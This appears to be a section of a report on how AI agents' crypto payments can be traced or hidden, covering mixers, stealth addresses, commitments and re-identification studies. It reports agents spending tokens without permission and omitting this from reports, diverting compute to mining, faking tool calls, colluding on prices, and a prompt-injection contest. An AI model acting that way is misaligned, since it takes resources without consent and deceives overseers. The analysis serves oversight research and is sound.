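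She can't determine from the ledger which software paid. The signature shows only that someone or something used the wallet's key. That could have been the agent, a script she had forgotten about, a thief's program with a copy of the key, or an employee. A strong daily rhythm in the payments suggests that people are starting the work. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, but 0.12 for payers in the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious ones. The rhythm doesn't distinguish an agent from a script, because a person can start either one in the morning, and both can run all night. To find out which software paid, she needs the agent's logs, or those of the company that hosts it. If a log includes the transaction's identifier, she can match it to the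 ledger entry.

Identifying who controlled the software also takes records from outside the ledger. Analysts can often tell from the ledger that several addresses belong together, but not whose they are. Bitquery found that 20 wallets had submitted nine out of ten payments on Base, and that one source had funded all 20 in the same instalments. It concluded that the wallets were a single facilitator but could not find out whose. The only address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled nothing on Base in that period. With an agent, investigators may also need to identify both the operator and the user.

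The ledger is most likely to mislead the owner about authorisation. Every x402 payment is authorised in the technical sense that it carries a valid signature. But the signature would be just as valid if a web page had tricked the agent into paying, or if the agent had misread its budget. To find out whether she asked for the payment, the owner has to compare it with her instructions and with the agent's record of why it paid. Some wallets are themselves programs on the blockchain and can enforce a spending limit there. The ledger can then show that a $3 payment was within the limit, but not that it served her purposes.

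Most of these outside records belong to the operator, who may have reasons to delete or edit them. The public ledger is a valuable check because an investigator who knows the address that made a payment can see whether the operator left it out of the accounts. But the check misses payments from a second wallet that nobody mentioned.

### Following the money to a person

The obvious reply is that investigators have been putting names to addresses for years, with the help of companies that know their customers.

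In the Gratkowski case, for example, federal investigators were looking into a website that sold child sexual abuse material for Bitcoin. An outside firm analysed the blockchain and identified a group of addresses that the website controlled. The investigators then subpoenaed Coinbase for information on customers who had paid any of those addresses, and Richard Gratkowski was one of those customers. The information helped them get a warrant to search his house, where they found a hard drive with illegal material. He admitted being a customer of the site.

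The same method should work on many agents' wallets. Anyone can see on the ledger that the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times were first funded from the exchanges Binance and Gate. Ling and colleagues chose not to identify anyone behind pseudonymous addresses, but the exchanges may well know which customers made those withdrawals. Investigators can also approach stablecoin issuers. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, which Circle can freeze even at an address whose owner it doesn't know.

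Payments made through x402 are not anonymous. If a user funds an agent from an exchange account in their own name, one legal demand to the exchange would probably be enough to identify them if the exchange cooperates.

But the exchange names only the account holder, which proves less about an agent's payment than it did about Gratkowski's. He had chosen the purchase himself, and the search of his house confirmed it. The account holder behind an agent's wallet may be a user who never knew about the payment, or a developer who funded the wallet for someone else. If it is a hosting company that pays for thousands of customers from one wallet, only the company's own records can show which customer's agent paid, and without them the payment can't be traced past the company.

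The trail can also be misleading. Bitquery warns that almost every apparent funder of the 20 facilitator wallets was fake. Scammers create counterfeit tokens with names like those of real stablecoins and send them from addresses that resemble genuine ones. An investigator who compares only the first and last few characters of each address could trace the funding to someone who never sent any money.

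An agent that earns its own money would be harder to trace. If it sold summaries of court rulings for USDC and spent the income on data, an investigator who followed its money backwards would reach its customers, and then perhaps the exchanges where they bought their USDC. The agent's user might appear in that chain only as the source of the small deposit that first funded the agent.

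## How private payment systems hide amounts and parties

Cryptographers can hide who pays, who is paid and how much, though most systems hide only one or two of these. The cryptography is usually secure, and researchers who have re-identified users of these systems have mostly relied on other clues, such as when people paid, how much, and where the money went afterwards.

### New addresses

The simplest precaution is to use a new address for each payment, as Wang's AESP does for agents. Hundreds of addresses would normally require backing up hundreds of private keys, so AESP derives all the keys from one secret. For each payment, the software creates a short label containing the agent's identifier, the direction of the payment, a sequence number and a transaction number. It feeds the secret and the label into HKDF, a standard function for making many keys from one. The same inputs always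 give the same key, so the user can recreate every address later. Changing one character of the label gives a key with no visible relation to the others.

AESP lets an agent pay from its main address, from one separate address for all its outgoing payments on a blockchain, or from a new address each time. Only the last option stops an onlooker from grouping payments by address. The software keeps an encrypted record of the agent and spending policy behind each address, so the owner can still audit the payments. Wang plans to test how many of 1,000 such payments a clustering program can regroup, but gives no results yet.

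AESP's outgoing addresses hide the payer, while stealth addresses hide the payee. The payee publishes two public keys, and each payer uses them to compute a new address that only the payee can spend from. *Anonymity Analysis of the Umbra Stealth Address Scheme on Ethereum* (Kovács and Seres, 2023) describes the version used by Umbra, a service for stealth payments on Ethereum and related networks.

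The scheme uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Everyone knows a starting point G. Multiplying G by a number n is easy, but there is no practical way to recover n from the result, so n can serve as a private key and nG as the matching public key. A stealth payment then takes four steps:

1. The payee picks two secret numbers, a for viewing and b for spending, and publishes A = aG and B = bG.
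2. The payer picks a random number k and computes c = hash(kA). A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can feasibly turn back.
3. The payer sends the money to the address that belongs to the public key P = cG + B, and publishes K = kG alongside the payment.
4. The payee computes hash(aK). This gives the same c, because aK and kA both equal akG. If cG + B matches P, the payment is theirs, and the private key for it is c + b.

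The payer knows c but not b, so they can't take the money back. The payee has to run step 4 on every stealth payment anyone makes, which is slow. They can have someone else do the search by sharing the viewing number a, which doesn't let that person spend the money.

Stealth addresses leave the payer and the amount public. They are also more complex than an x402 seller needs, since they are meant for payers who can't ask the payee for a fresh address. An x402 seller already answers every request with payment details and could include a new address each time. It is harder for the seller to manage the money once it is spread across hundreds of addresses.

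Kovács and Seres found the real recipients of 48.5% of Umbra payments on Ethereum, 25.8% on Polygon, 52.6% on Optimism and 65.7% on Arbitrum. Many recipients had moved the money straight to the address they had used to register with Umbra. Some had paid themselves, probably as a test. Others had gathered money from several stealth addresses at a single address, which shows that the payments had one recipient, but not who it was. AESP's agents also gather money at a single address when they return leftover funds to the user's vault.

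### Hidden amounts

To hide an amount, the payer puts a commitment on the ledger instead. A commitment is a sealed value that nobody can read or change until its maker opens it. The standard kind for payments is the Pedersen commitment, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991:

C = vG + rH

In the commitment C = vG + rH, v is the amount and r is a random number that the payer keeps secret. G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows what number G must be multiplied by to get H. If the commitment were only vG, an onlooker could compute vG for every likely price and see which one matches. Adding rH means that C reveals nothing about the amount, because for any amount there is some r that would give the same C. The payer also can't later claim to have committed to a different amount. That would take a second pair of v and r that gives the same C, and anyone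 who had both pairs could work out the number that links G and H.

Adding a commitment to v₁ and a commitment to v₂ gives (v₁ + v₂)G + (r₁ + r₂)H, which is a commitment to v₁ + v₂. Suppose an agent has $20.00 and pays a law service $0.50, leaving $19.50 in change. The ledger shows a commitment to each of these three amounts. If the agent chooses the random numbers so that they also balance, the first commitment minus the other two is zero. Anyone can check this to confirm that the agent created no money, without learning any of the amounts.

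The balance check alone doesn't stop an agent from creating money. An agent with $20 could write one commitment to $1,000 and another to −$980, and the total would still balance. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so −980 is represented by a very large number, which the commitment hides. The agent could then abandon the −$980 and spend the $1,000. To prevent this, each commitment needs a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that the amount lies between zero and some limit. The agent can make one by writing the amount in binary, committing to each digit separately, and proving that every digit is 0 or 1. The digit commitments, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, must then add up to the original commitment. Newer methods such as Bulletproofs make these proofs much shorter.

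The cryptography company TACEO has built a version of x402 with hidden amounts. Its commitments use a hash function, so adding two of them doesn't give a commitment to the total. TACEO's *The Privacy Gap in Agent Payments* explains that the agent instead splits the amount into three encrypted shares and sends one to each of three operators, who update the balances together. No single operator learns the amount, but all three could reconstruct it if they colluded. The agent also proves that the amount fits into 80 binary digits (a range check). Making the proof takes about 400 milliseconds. The system runs as a demonstration on a test network.

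Both addresses and the time of each payment stay public. In TACEO's example, an observer can see that an agent paid a server fourteen times on Tuesday, but not how much. This hides very little if the seller has fixed prices, since they are easy to look up. TACEO mainly has in mind sellers that negotiate a different price with each customer. It sees an advantage in the fact that the ledger would no longer show which customers paid more than others, which protects the seller but may well hurt the agent's user.

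### Shielded pools

A shielded pool hides the link between payer and payee by putting many people's money in one place. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a mixer that the US sanctioned from 2022 to 2025. It runs as programs on Ethereum and several other blockchains, and no company holds the money. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains how it works.

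Suppose the heart-monitor company wants to fund its agent's wallet without revealing its main address. Its software generates two random numbers, which together form a secret note, and hashes them into a commitment. The company sends this commitment to the pool with a fixed sum, such as 100 USDC. The pool adds the commitment to a Merkle tree. To build the tree, it hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any commitment would change the root, and showing that a commitment is one of a million in the tree takes only 20 hashes.

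To withdraw, the company must show that it made one of the deposits without showing which one. Its software produces a zero-knowledge proof that the company knows a note whose commitment is in the tree. This proof alone would let the company withdraw repeatedly, so the software also publishes a nullifier, a hash of one of the two numbers in the note. The proof guarantees that the nullifier comes from the same note as the commitment. Each note has only one nullifier, and the pool rejects any nullifier it has already recorded. Without the note, nobody can tell which commitment a nullifier belongs to.

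The pool then pays the 100 USDC to a fresh address. That address has no ether to pay the network fee, and if the company sent ether from its main address, it would create a link between the two addresses, which it wanted to avoid. A relayer can submit the withdrawal instead and keep a small part of the money as a fee. The relayer can't redirect the rest, because the proof is valid only for the recipient the company chose.

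The pool hides where the agent's money came from, but not how the agent spends it. If the agent then pays sellers over x402, the stranger from the earlier example still sees a week of medical, legal and travel purchases by one wallet, but can't link the wallet to the company. A pool of USDC also depends on Circle, which can block the pool's address and freeze everybody's money.

Zcash, a currency launched in 2016, goes further by letting people pay each other inside the pool. Such a payment publishes nullifiers for the old notes, commitments for the new ones, and a proof that the amounts balance. The ledger shows no address or amount. *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2018) found that only 6,934 of the more than 2.2 million transactions up to January 2018 were entirely private. The rest were public on at least one side.

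Railgun offers similar private transfers for ordinary tokens on Ethereum, in any amount. It has much the same problem as Zcash had. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026) found in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* that only 15% of all the ether ever deposited was still in Railgun's pool, and concluded that most people use Railgun as a simple mixer. An agent could make fully private purchases through Railgun, but only from sellers who accept payment inside the pool.

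### Cash with blind signatures

Private digital payments are older than blockchains. In 1982, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a way for a bank to sign a digital coin without seeing it, a bit like signing a slip of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

The bank has two public numbers, n and e, and a secret number d. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by n. The bank chooses its numbers so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. Its signature on a coin number x is xᵈ. To get this signature without revealing x, the agent picks a random number t and sends the bank x·tᵉ. The bank raises that to the power d, which gives xᵈ·t. The agent divides by t to get xᵈ.

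A small example shows that this works, with n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, x = 5 and t = 2. The agent computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the bank the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The bank computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28. The agent divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. Anyone can verify the coin, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The bank has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14, so it will not recognise the coin when the coin comes back. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the coin number first.

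Since the bank can't see what it signs, it uses a different key for each coin value. It debits the user's account when it signs. The seller sends each coin to the bank right away, and the bank checks the coin's number against a list of spent coins, which serves the same purpose as the list of nullifiers in a shielded pool.

GNU Taler, a free-software payment system, is based on this idea but deliberately protects only the payer. Sellers must deposit the coins they receive with the issuer, so the issuer knows how much each seller earns and the tax authorities can find out. If the heart-monitor company's agent used Taler, the issuer would know that the company had withdrawn $20 and that the law service had received $4.50, but not that one had paid the other. No one could get that link from the issuer's records, even with a court order. An agent that earned its own money would be a payee, so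 the issuer could see its income.

This would suit small payments because nothing goes on a blockchain and nobody pays a network fee. But both sides need to trust the same issuer with their money. The agent also has to withdraw its coins in advance, since withdrawing exactly 50 cents one second before a 50-cent purchase would identify it as the buyer.

### Payment channels and trusted hardware

A payment channel keeps most payments off the blockchain. Li and colleagues give the example of a client who locks up $100 in a channel with a seller. When the client pays $10, both sign a statement that the client now has $90 and the seller $10. They can replace this statement as often as they like, and only the last one goes to the blockchain. Zhang and colleagues list Tempo, the blockchain company behind MPP, among the projects that take this general approach. The public can see who opened a channel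 with whom and the final split, but not the individual payments.

Li and colleagues' A402 hides this too by adding a vault. Agents deposit money in the vault, which opens channels with sellers in its own records, forwards the agents' requests and tracks the balances. When a seller wants its money, the vault pays the total in a single transaction. The public sees the deposits and these totals.

The vault's software sees everything, including the requests. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program's memory from whoever controls the machine. This is supposed to stop the vault's owner from reading the requests. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it is running, so agents can check the program before they deposit anything. If the vault goes offline, users can recover their money through the blockchain after a waiting period.

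In tests on one large server with 100 simulated clients, A402 handled up to 2,875 requests a second. Each took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds, including 0.2 seconds to simulate the seller's work. Li and colleagues put the blockchain cost of 100 requests at $2.05, compared with $95.02 for x402. The cost comparison is not very realistic, because it assumes that each x402 payment incurs 94 cents in Ethereum fees. No facilitator would pay that to settle a five-cent query, and x402 sellers mostly use cheaper blockchains such as Base. The speed is more impressive, although the network delays were also simulated.

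The main weakness is trust in the hardware. Li and colleagues used AMD processors, and their analysis excludes leaks through side channels such as timing or memory access patterns. *SoK: Cryptocurrency Mixing and Anonymity* (Mariani, Perešíni and Homoliak, 2025, updated 2026) surveyed 22 privacy systems and concluded that all those relying on such hardware would expose their users' data if someone broke its security. A402 also requires sellers to run their services on trusted hardware, so a company like Nansen would have to rebuild part of its system to join. A vault with only a few customers hides little, because an onlooker can try to match deposits to payouts.

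### A crowd of fifty

Pools, blind signatures and vaults all hide a payer in a crowd, the anonymity set. With 50 equally likely payers, an observer who guesses at random is right 2% of the time. In practice some payers are likelier than others. Mariani and colleagues measure the effective size of the crowd as

k = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is the probability that a particular person is the payer. If all 50 are equally likely, k is 50. If one of them is nearly certain, k is close to 1.

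Suppose 50 users have each made one deposit in a pool that accepts any amount, and nobody has transferred money within it. The heart-monitor company deposited $20 at nine on Monday morning. At eleven, someone withdraws $19 to a new wallet, and an observer wants to know whose money it is.

Thirty of the users deposited less than $19, which rules them out. Of the remaining 20, four made their deposits within the past day. The observer knows that about half of all withdrawals come within a day of the deposit, so gives these four half the probability, or 12.5% each. The other 16 get 3.1% each. Then the new wallet starts buying from a law service that the company's main address also paid last month. The observer thinks this is ten times as likely if the wallet belongs to the company as if it belongs to someone else.

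| Clues used | Possible payers | Probability for the company | Effective size of the crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 2% | 50 |
| Amount | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| Amount and timing | 20 | 12.5% | 12.8 |
| Amount, timing and behaviour | 20 | 59% | 2.8 |

It would still be truthful to advertise the pool as having 50 users. The result depends a lot on the last guess. If the observer thinks the pattern is only three times as likely, the company's probability is 30% and the effective size is 7.7. Neither result is proof, but an investigator or a competitor could use either one to decide where to look first.

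### Re-identification in real pools

Tornado Cash reported an anonymity set of 51,286 for its 1 ETH pool in August 2022, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). That figure counts deposits, and one person can make many. Mariani and colleagues report that 30,301 deposits in the 100 ETH pool came from 6,433 addresses. Rewards for leaving money in the pool didn't always improve privacy, because they attracted people who took little care to protect it.

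Careless users of a mixing pool reduce everyone else's privacy, because deposits that can be traced no longer help hide the others. *Tutela* (2022), a tool that checks how private someone's Ethereum and Tornado Cash use has been, flagged 42,800 of 97,300 deposits as potentially compromised. Excluding them reduced the pools' anonymity sets, the groups of deposits a withdrawal could have come from, by 37% on average. A set of 50 would shrink to about 32 at that rate.

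Using data up to August 2024 from three blockchains, Cristodaro and colleagues linked 5.1% to 12.6% of Tornado Cash withdrawals to deposits, depending on the blockchain. They found these links where people had used the same address to deposit and withdraw, or had sent money directly between the two addresses. Adding a guess based on timing raised the share to as much as 34.7%. The guess pairs each deposit with the next withdrawal, which is weak evidence in a busy pool because another withdrawal always follows, whether or not the same person made it. The statistical test they describe covers the direct transfers but not the timing guess, so the lower figures are much more reliable.

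Huseynov and colleagues linked 17.65% of Railgun's ether withdrawals on Ethereum to a single deposit or depositor. They also searched for combinations of deposits that add up to a withdrawal. Under one choice of settings, this reduced the median withdrawal's anonymity by 3.42 bits, which is equivalent to having about eleven times fewer possible sources. Some of that loss may come from their assumption that the money entered the pool within the previous 30 days, since they estimate elsewhere that ether stays for about 183 days on average.

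These studies use only ledger data. An observer who can also see internet traffic may do better. Huseynov and colleagues cite an attack that matched people to their transactions over 95% of the time by comparing when their wallets contacted the blockchain with when transactions appeared.

### Why agents may stand out

None of these measurements separates agents from other users, so it is uncertain how well agents would hide in a pool. One reason to expect them to do worse than people is that an agent that pays for the same service on a schedule leaves the same clues each time, which an observer can combine.

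Suppose the company refills the agent's wallet through the pool every Monday, and each time the observer can narrow the 50 users down to 20. If the other users use the pool independently, each has a 40% chance of being among the 20 in any given week. After two weeks, about eight of the other 49 would have been among the 20 both times (49 × 0.4²). After five weeks, the expected number is 0.5, and the company may well be the only one left. The observer has to know that the five withdrawals belong together, which is obvious if they all go to the same wallet. Using a new wallet each week would help, unless the wallets all buy from the same three sellers.

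Predictable habits weakened the privacy of Zcash's shielded pool in its early years. Founders and miners had to put newly created coins into the pool, and they took them out again in recognisable patterns. Kappos and colleagues traced 65.6% of the value withdrawn from the pool to these two groups and another 3.5% to other users. This left anyone hiding in the pool with a much smaller crowd than the totals suggested. The founders changed their habits after the researchers told them about the findings.

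Agents also tend to spend money quickly. Huseynov and colleagues advise leaving money in a pool for weeks or months, but the x402 wallets that Chainalysis studied usually start spending within minutes of their first deposit. An agent that withdrew from a pool that quickly would be hidden only among the most recent depositors. Its user could keep a reserve in the pool in advance, but this would tie up money.

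Software can avoid most of the mistakes that make people's withdrawals traceable. Of the 8,398 Railgun withdrawals that Huseynov and colleagues linked to deposits, 6,715 involved a reused address, a direct transfer between the deposit and withdrawal addresses, or a user who submitted the withdrawal from a deposit address instead of using a relayer. A well-written agent would do none of these. If thousands of agents ran the same software and withdrew the same standard sums at random times, each would make the others harder to trace. But a single agent with an unusual job and a fixed timetable would be fairly easy to pick out.

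### What each observer still sees

The table below omits the agent's operator because none of these techniques hides a payment from whoever runs the software that makes it. Sellers always see the request, and usually the internet address it came from. If the agent pays through x402, the facilitator can still receive the web address and description that Stantchev worried about, even if the ledger entry is completely hidden.

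| Technique | Public | Seller | Company or service in between | State, beyond what the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New address per payment (AESP) | Amount, seller, one-time payer address | Amount, one-time payer address | Facilitator: the same as the seller | Facilitator's logs; the name behind the funding, if it can trace it |
| Stealth address (Umbra) | Payer's address and amount, but not the payee | Payer's address and amount | Relayer: the payee's withdrawal address | Names from exchanges on either side |
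| Hidden amounts (TACEO) | Both addresses and the time | Payer's address and amount | Facilitator: both addresses and the amount | Amounts, from the seller or from all three operators together |
| Mixer (Tornado Cash) | Deposits, withdrawals and later purchases, but not which deposit funded which withdrawal | Amount, fresh payer address | Relayer: the withdrawal address | The depositor's name, from an exchange; no company has the missing link |
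| Payment inside a pool (Zcash, Railgun) | That a payment took place | Amount | Relayer, if any: the time and perhaps an internet address | Whatever the payer or seller hands over |
| Blind signatures (GNU Taler) | Nothing | Amount | Issuer: the user's withdrawals and the seller's income, but not the link | The issuer's records |
| Hardware vault (A402) | Deposits and total payouts | Amount, the client's identifier | Vault's owner: nothing if the hardware holds, everything if it fails | The seller's records; the vault's only if someone can get them out |

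## What agents and their operators could do with hidden payments

Cryptography that hides the heart-monitor company's purchases from its competitors would also hide a thief's purchases. People worry about at least four different wrongs when agents can pay privately. A person may use an agent to launder money or buy something illegal. An outsider may hijack an agent and use it to steal. An agent may spend money in a way its user never wanted. Several agents may pay one another for something that none of them had permission to do. Different people need the payment record in each case, and the evidence ranges from government crime statistics to thought experiments.

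### A person who uses an agent for crime

If an agent does what its user wants, the user won't complain, so the payment record is useful mainly to outsiders such as the police, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer. Suppose someone has an agent buy stolen passwords with USDC. On a public ledger, investigators who know the seller's address could trace the buyer through an exchange, as they did with Richard Gratkowski. Whether an agent made the purchase matters only if the user claims it acted without being asked, and then investigators need the instructions the user typed.

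Official figures on hidden payments cover crime in general and don't list agents separately. According to the US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), North Korea stole at least $2.8 billion in digital assets between January 2024 and September 2025, including $1.5 billion in a single theft. Its hackers frequently use mixers, as do ransomware groups, money launderers and people who trade on illegal online markets.

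The Treasury gives no total for criminal money in mixers. Its closest figure is for money sent from mixers to bridges, which exchange assets on one blockchain for assets on another. Since May 2020, more than 50 bridges have received about $1.6 billion from mixers, including over $900 million that went to one bridge that launderers linked to North Korea had used. This figure is a poor measure of crime because it includes money from lawful users, who may want to hide their wealth, business payments or donations, and leaves out mixed money that never crossed a bridge.

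Agents mostly pay in stablecoins. The US Treasury found that criminals' direct deposits of stablecoins into mixers appear to be low, though criminals may hide stablecoins in other ways. It also notes that a mixer that takes custody of people's money must register, keep records and report suspicious activity. A mixer that complies can tell the police who its customers are, even though the public can't see them.

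An agent could make money laundering cheaper by doing tedious clerical work that criminals now do themselves or pay others to do. This is plausible, but the Treasury's figures can't confirm it.

### An outsider who hijacks an agent

Agents read web pages, emails and messages from strangers, and they don't reliably distinguish information from instructions. A stranger can exploit this to make an agent pay them. In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa put it in charge of a pot of money, told it never to release any, and charged people for each attempt to persuade it to pay out. The 482nd attempt succeeded and won about $47,000. The contest involved no theft, but it showed that a message alone can be enough to make an agent send real money.

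Thieves can also attack the operator. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it send out 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The agent's maintainer said the intruder had not manipulated the AI model.

When someone hijacks an agent to steal money, the victim wants as many people as possible to be able to read the payment record. Within seconds, a public ledger shows everyone where the money went, so exchanges can watch for it and, if it is in USDC, Circle can freeze it. To prove the hijacking, the user also needs the agent's logs, including the text it read just before it paid.

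Secrecy is only part of the danger. Davidovic and Tourpe say the main risk of agent payments is that adaptive systems will make irreversible payments without proper controls or accountability. An ordinary x402 payment is public but irreversible. The owner of a hijacked agent might recover more money from a card payment, which the public can't see but a bank can reverse, than from a public stablecoin payment.

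### An agent that spends against its user's wishes

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the clearest documented case. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model had to update a crypto trading app and get its code to run on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, which required a small fee in test tokens. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After it failed to get free ones, it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens and used them.

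The logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI considered this reasoning the main risk, because the model treated its guess that nobody would be harmed as a substitute for the owner's consent.

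Sepolia is a public ledger, so for three months anyone could have looked up the payment, but nobody had a reason to. Nobody could have identified the model from the entry either, because anyone who knew the public phrase could have signed it. OpenAI found the payment on 25 September while auditing earlier runs, and the useful record was the log of the model's reasoning. OpenAI then blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring of what models do.

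Such delays are not unusual. OpenAI disclosed other incidents at about the same time, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A permanent ledger helps here because the June entry was still there in September, when an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to audit.

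An agent can also get resources without paying anyone. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how an agent called ROME did this during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had diverted some of the processors meant for its own training to mining and had opened a connection to an outside computer, though its tasks required neither.

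ROME made no purchase that a payment record could show. If the mining had paid out, a ledger might have shown income at some address without connecting that address to ROME. The evidence came from the firewall and the agent's logs, and only the operator had both.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects ROME with an old warning from safety researchers about "convergent instrumental goals", things such as money and computing that an AI system would find useful for almost any aim. The OpenAI case fits this quite well, since the model took tokens to finish an ordinary programming task. ROME fits less clearly because mining didn't help with its tasks. Neither case shows an agent saving money to keep running without its operator, which is what people fear most.

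Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who say that agents have taken actions in accounts independently of users' instructions. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's logs, because a bank can't easily tell whether an agent disobeyed or the user gave a vague instruction and regrets it. The user could at least find any resulting payment on a bank statement.

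Google's AP2 keeps evidence of what information each party received, which helps when they dispute a transaction. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that this evidence doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. The user may be able to prove exactly what happened and still lose the money.

### Agents that pay one another

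Suppose the heart-monitor company has a purchasing agent that needs a safety certificate by Friday. It pays $40 to a testing laboratory's agent, which issues the certificate without running the test. Neither company approved this. The public ledger would show $40 moving between two addresses, just as it would if the payment were for an honest test. Each operator could find its own agent's half of the deal in its logs, but someone would have to combine the two halves or read the agents' messages to each other to see that the payment was a bribe.

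This example is invented, and most of the concern about such deals rests on argument rather than experiments. The closest experiments involve no payments between the agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Investigators who looked only for payments between the sellers would have missed this behaviour.

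A payment trail can also suggest a conspiracy where there is none. Davidovic and Tourpe warn of correlated behaviour among agents. If a thousand agents run the same model and read the same news, they may all pay the same seller within a minute without communicating with each other.

The largest documented case of agents acting together without permission is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reconstructed much of what they did. It relied mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators worked out how the agents had divided up the work by tracing messages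 to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had gaps, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

So to understand a group of agents, an investigator probably needs their messages and logs more than their payments. The faked entries are still a reason to want a second record on computers that the agents can't alter. A public ledger could be that record for agents that do pay each other.

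### Must a runaway agent buy its computing?

Payments could give people a way to control an agent that no longer answers to any operator. The agent would need computers to run on, and their owners usually charge for use, so it would have to keep paying. Each time it paid, a firm could refuse the payment or someone could trace it. If payments become untraceable, people lose one of the few ways to find the agent and cut it off.

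The cost of computing gives this argument some support. If a capable model needs eight specialised processors at $2.50 an hour each, running one copy continuously costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year. An agent without a bank account would probably have to pay in cryptocurrency, which Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls a pathway into the economy for agents. On x402, a few firms are well placed to refuse such payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three facilitators handled 71% of the volume in May 2026.

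But an agent may be able to take computing power instead of buying it. ROME used processors that its operator was already paying for. Grigera Naón also mentions a report by the nonprofit Transluce, which found that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks. Agents might also exploit flaws in payment systems. Ling and colleagues tested x402's official software and one company's live service, and found flaws that let clients obtain paid services without paying properly. The leakage reached 100% in the worst cases. The researchers have reported the flaws to the companies concerned.

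Stolen money weakens the argument too, though less than stolen computing. One theft might pay for months of server time, but the agent would still have to spend the money, and the victim could follow it on a public ledger. Existing mixers make the money harder to follow. North Korea's hackers have laundered far larger sums than an agent would need to rent a few servers, without any payment system designed for agents.

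Donations may be the hardest case because nobody involved needs to break the law. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. A person ran the bot, so it had not escaped human control, but the donation shows that an AI system can attract money from people who find it interesting. A sympathiser could also rent servers for an AI system in their own name or lend it a home computer. Any payment record would then show an ordinary customer paying a bill, so making it public wouldn't help trace the system.

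It matters more whether the company that rents out the computing knows its customer. In *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 86 tasks that an AI system might need to complete to copy itself and keep running, including getting money and computing. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Current models are much stronger and may well get past checks that stopped models in early 2025.

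A cloud company can ask for a name whether the customer pays by card, on a public ledger or through a shielded pool. If the company doesn't ask, a public payment leaves a trail that may help later, but it doesn't stop the agent from renting the server. The argument therefore holds best for an agent that needs a lot of computing for a long time and has to get it from companies that check their customers, and it is weak for a small model running on a borrowed laptop.

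### How much risk private rails would add

Mixers and private currencies already exist, so the effect of letting agents pay privately by default should be judged against a world that already has these tools. US rules will not remove these options soon. In October 2026 FinCEN dropped its proposed rule on mixers and an older proposal on self-hosted wallets, as Pape (2026) reports in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*.

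| Case | What a private rail would take away | What investigators could still use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person uses an agent for crime | The path from an illegal seller's address to the buyer | The seller's records and the user's instructions to the agent |
| An outsider hijacks an agent | The thief's address, which exchanges and the issuer could watch | The fall in the victim's balance and the agent's logs |
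| An agent spends against its user's wishes | A public history to compare with the agent's own account | The operator's logs, and the user's view of any wallet they know about |
| Agents pay one another | A record that neither operator controls | Both operators' logs and the agents' messages |

At x402's present size, a private version would be of very little use to criminals with large sums to launder. Hodge counted $52.7 million in x402 payments over about 16 months. North Korea took about 28 times as much, $1.5 billion, in one theft, and nobody can hide that amount among 26-cent payments. Someone who wants to spend $200 on something illegal would gain more. Today they have to seek out a mixer, and an exchange that sees the deposit may ask questions. If millions of agents routinely paid privately, using a private system would no longer look suspicious.

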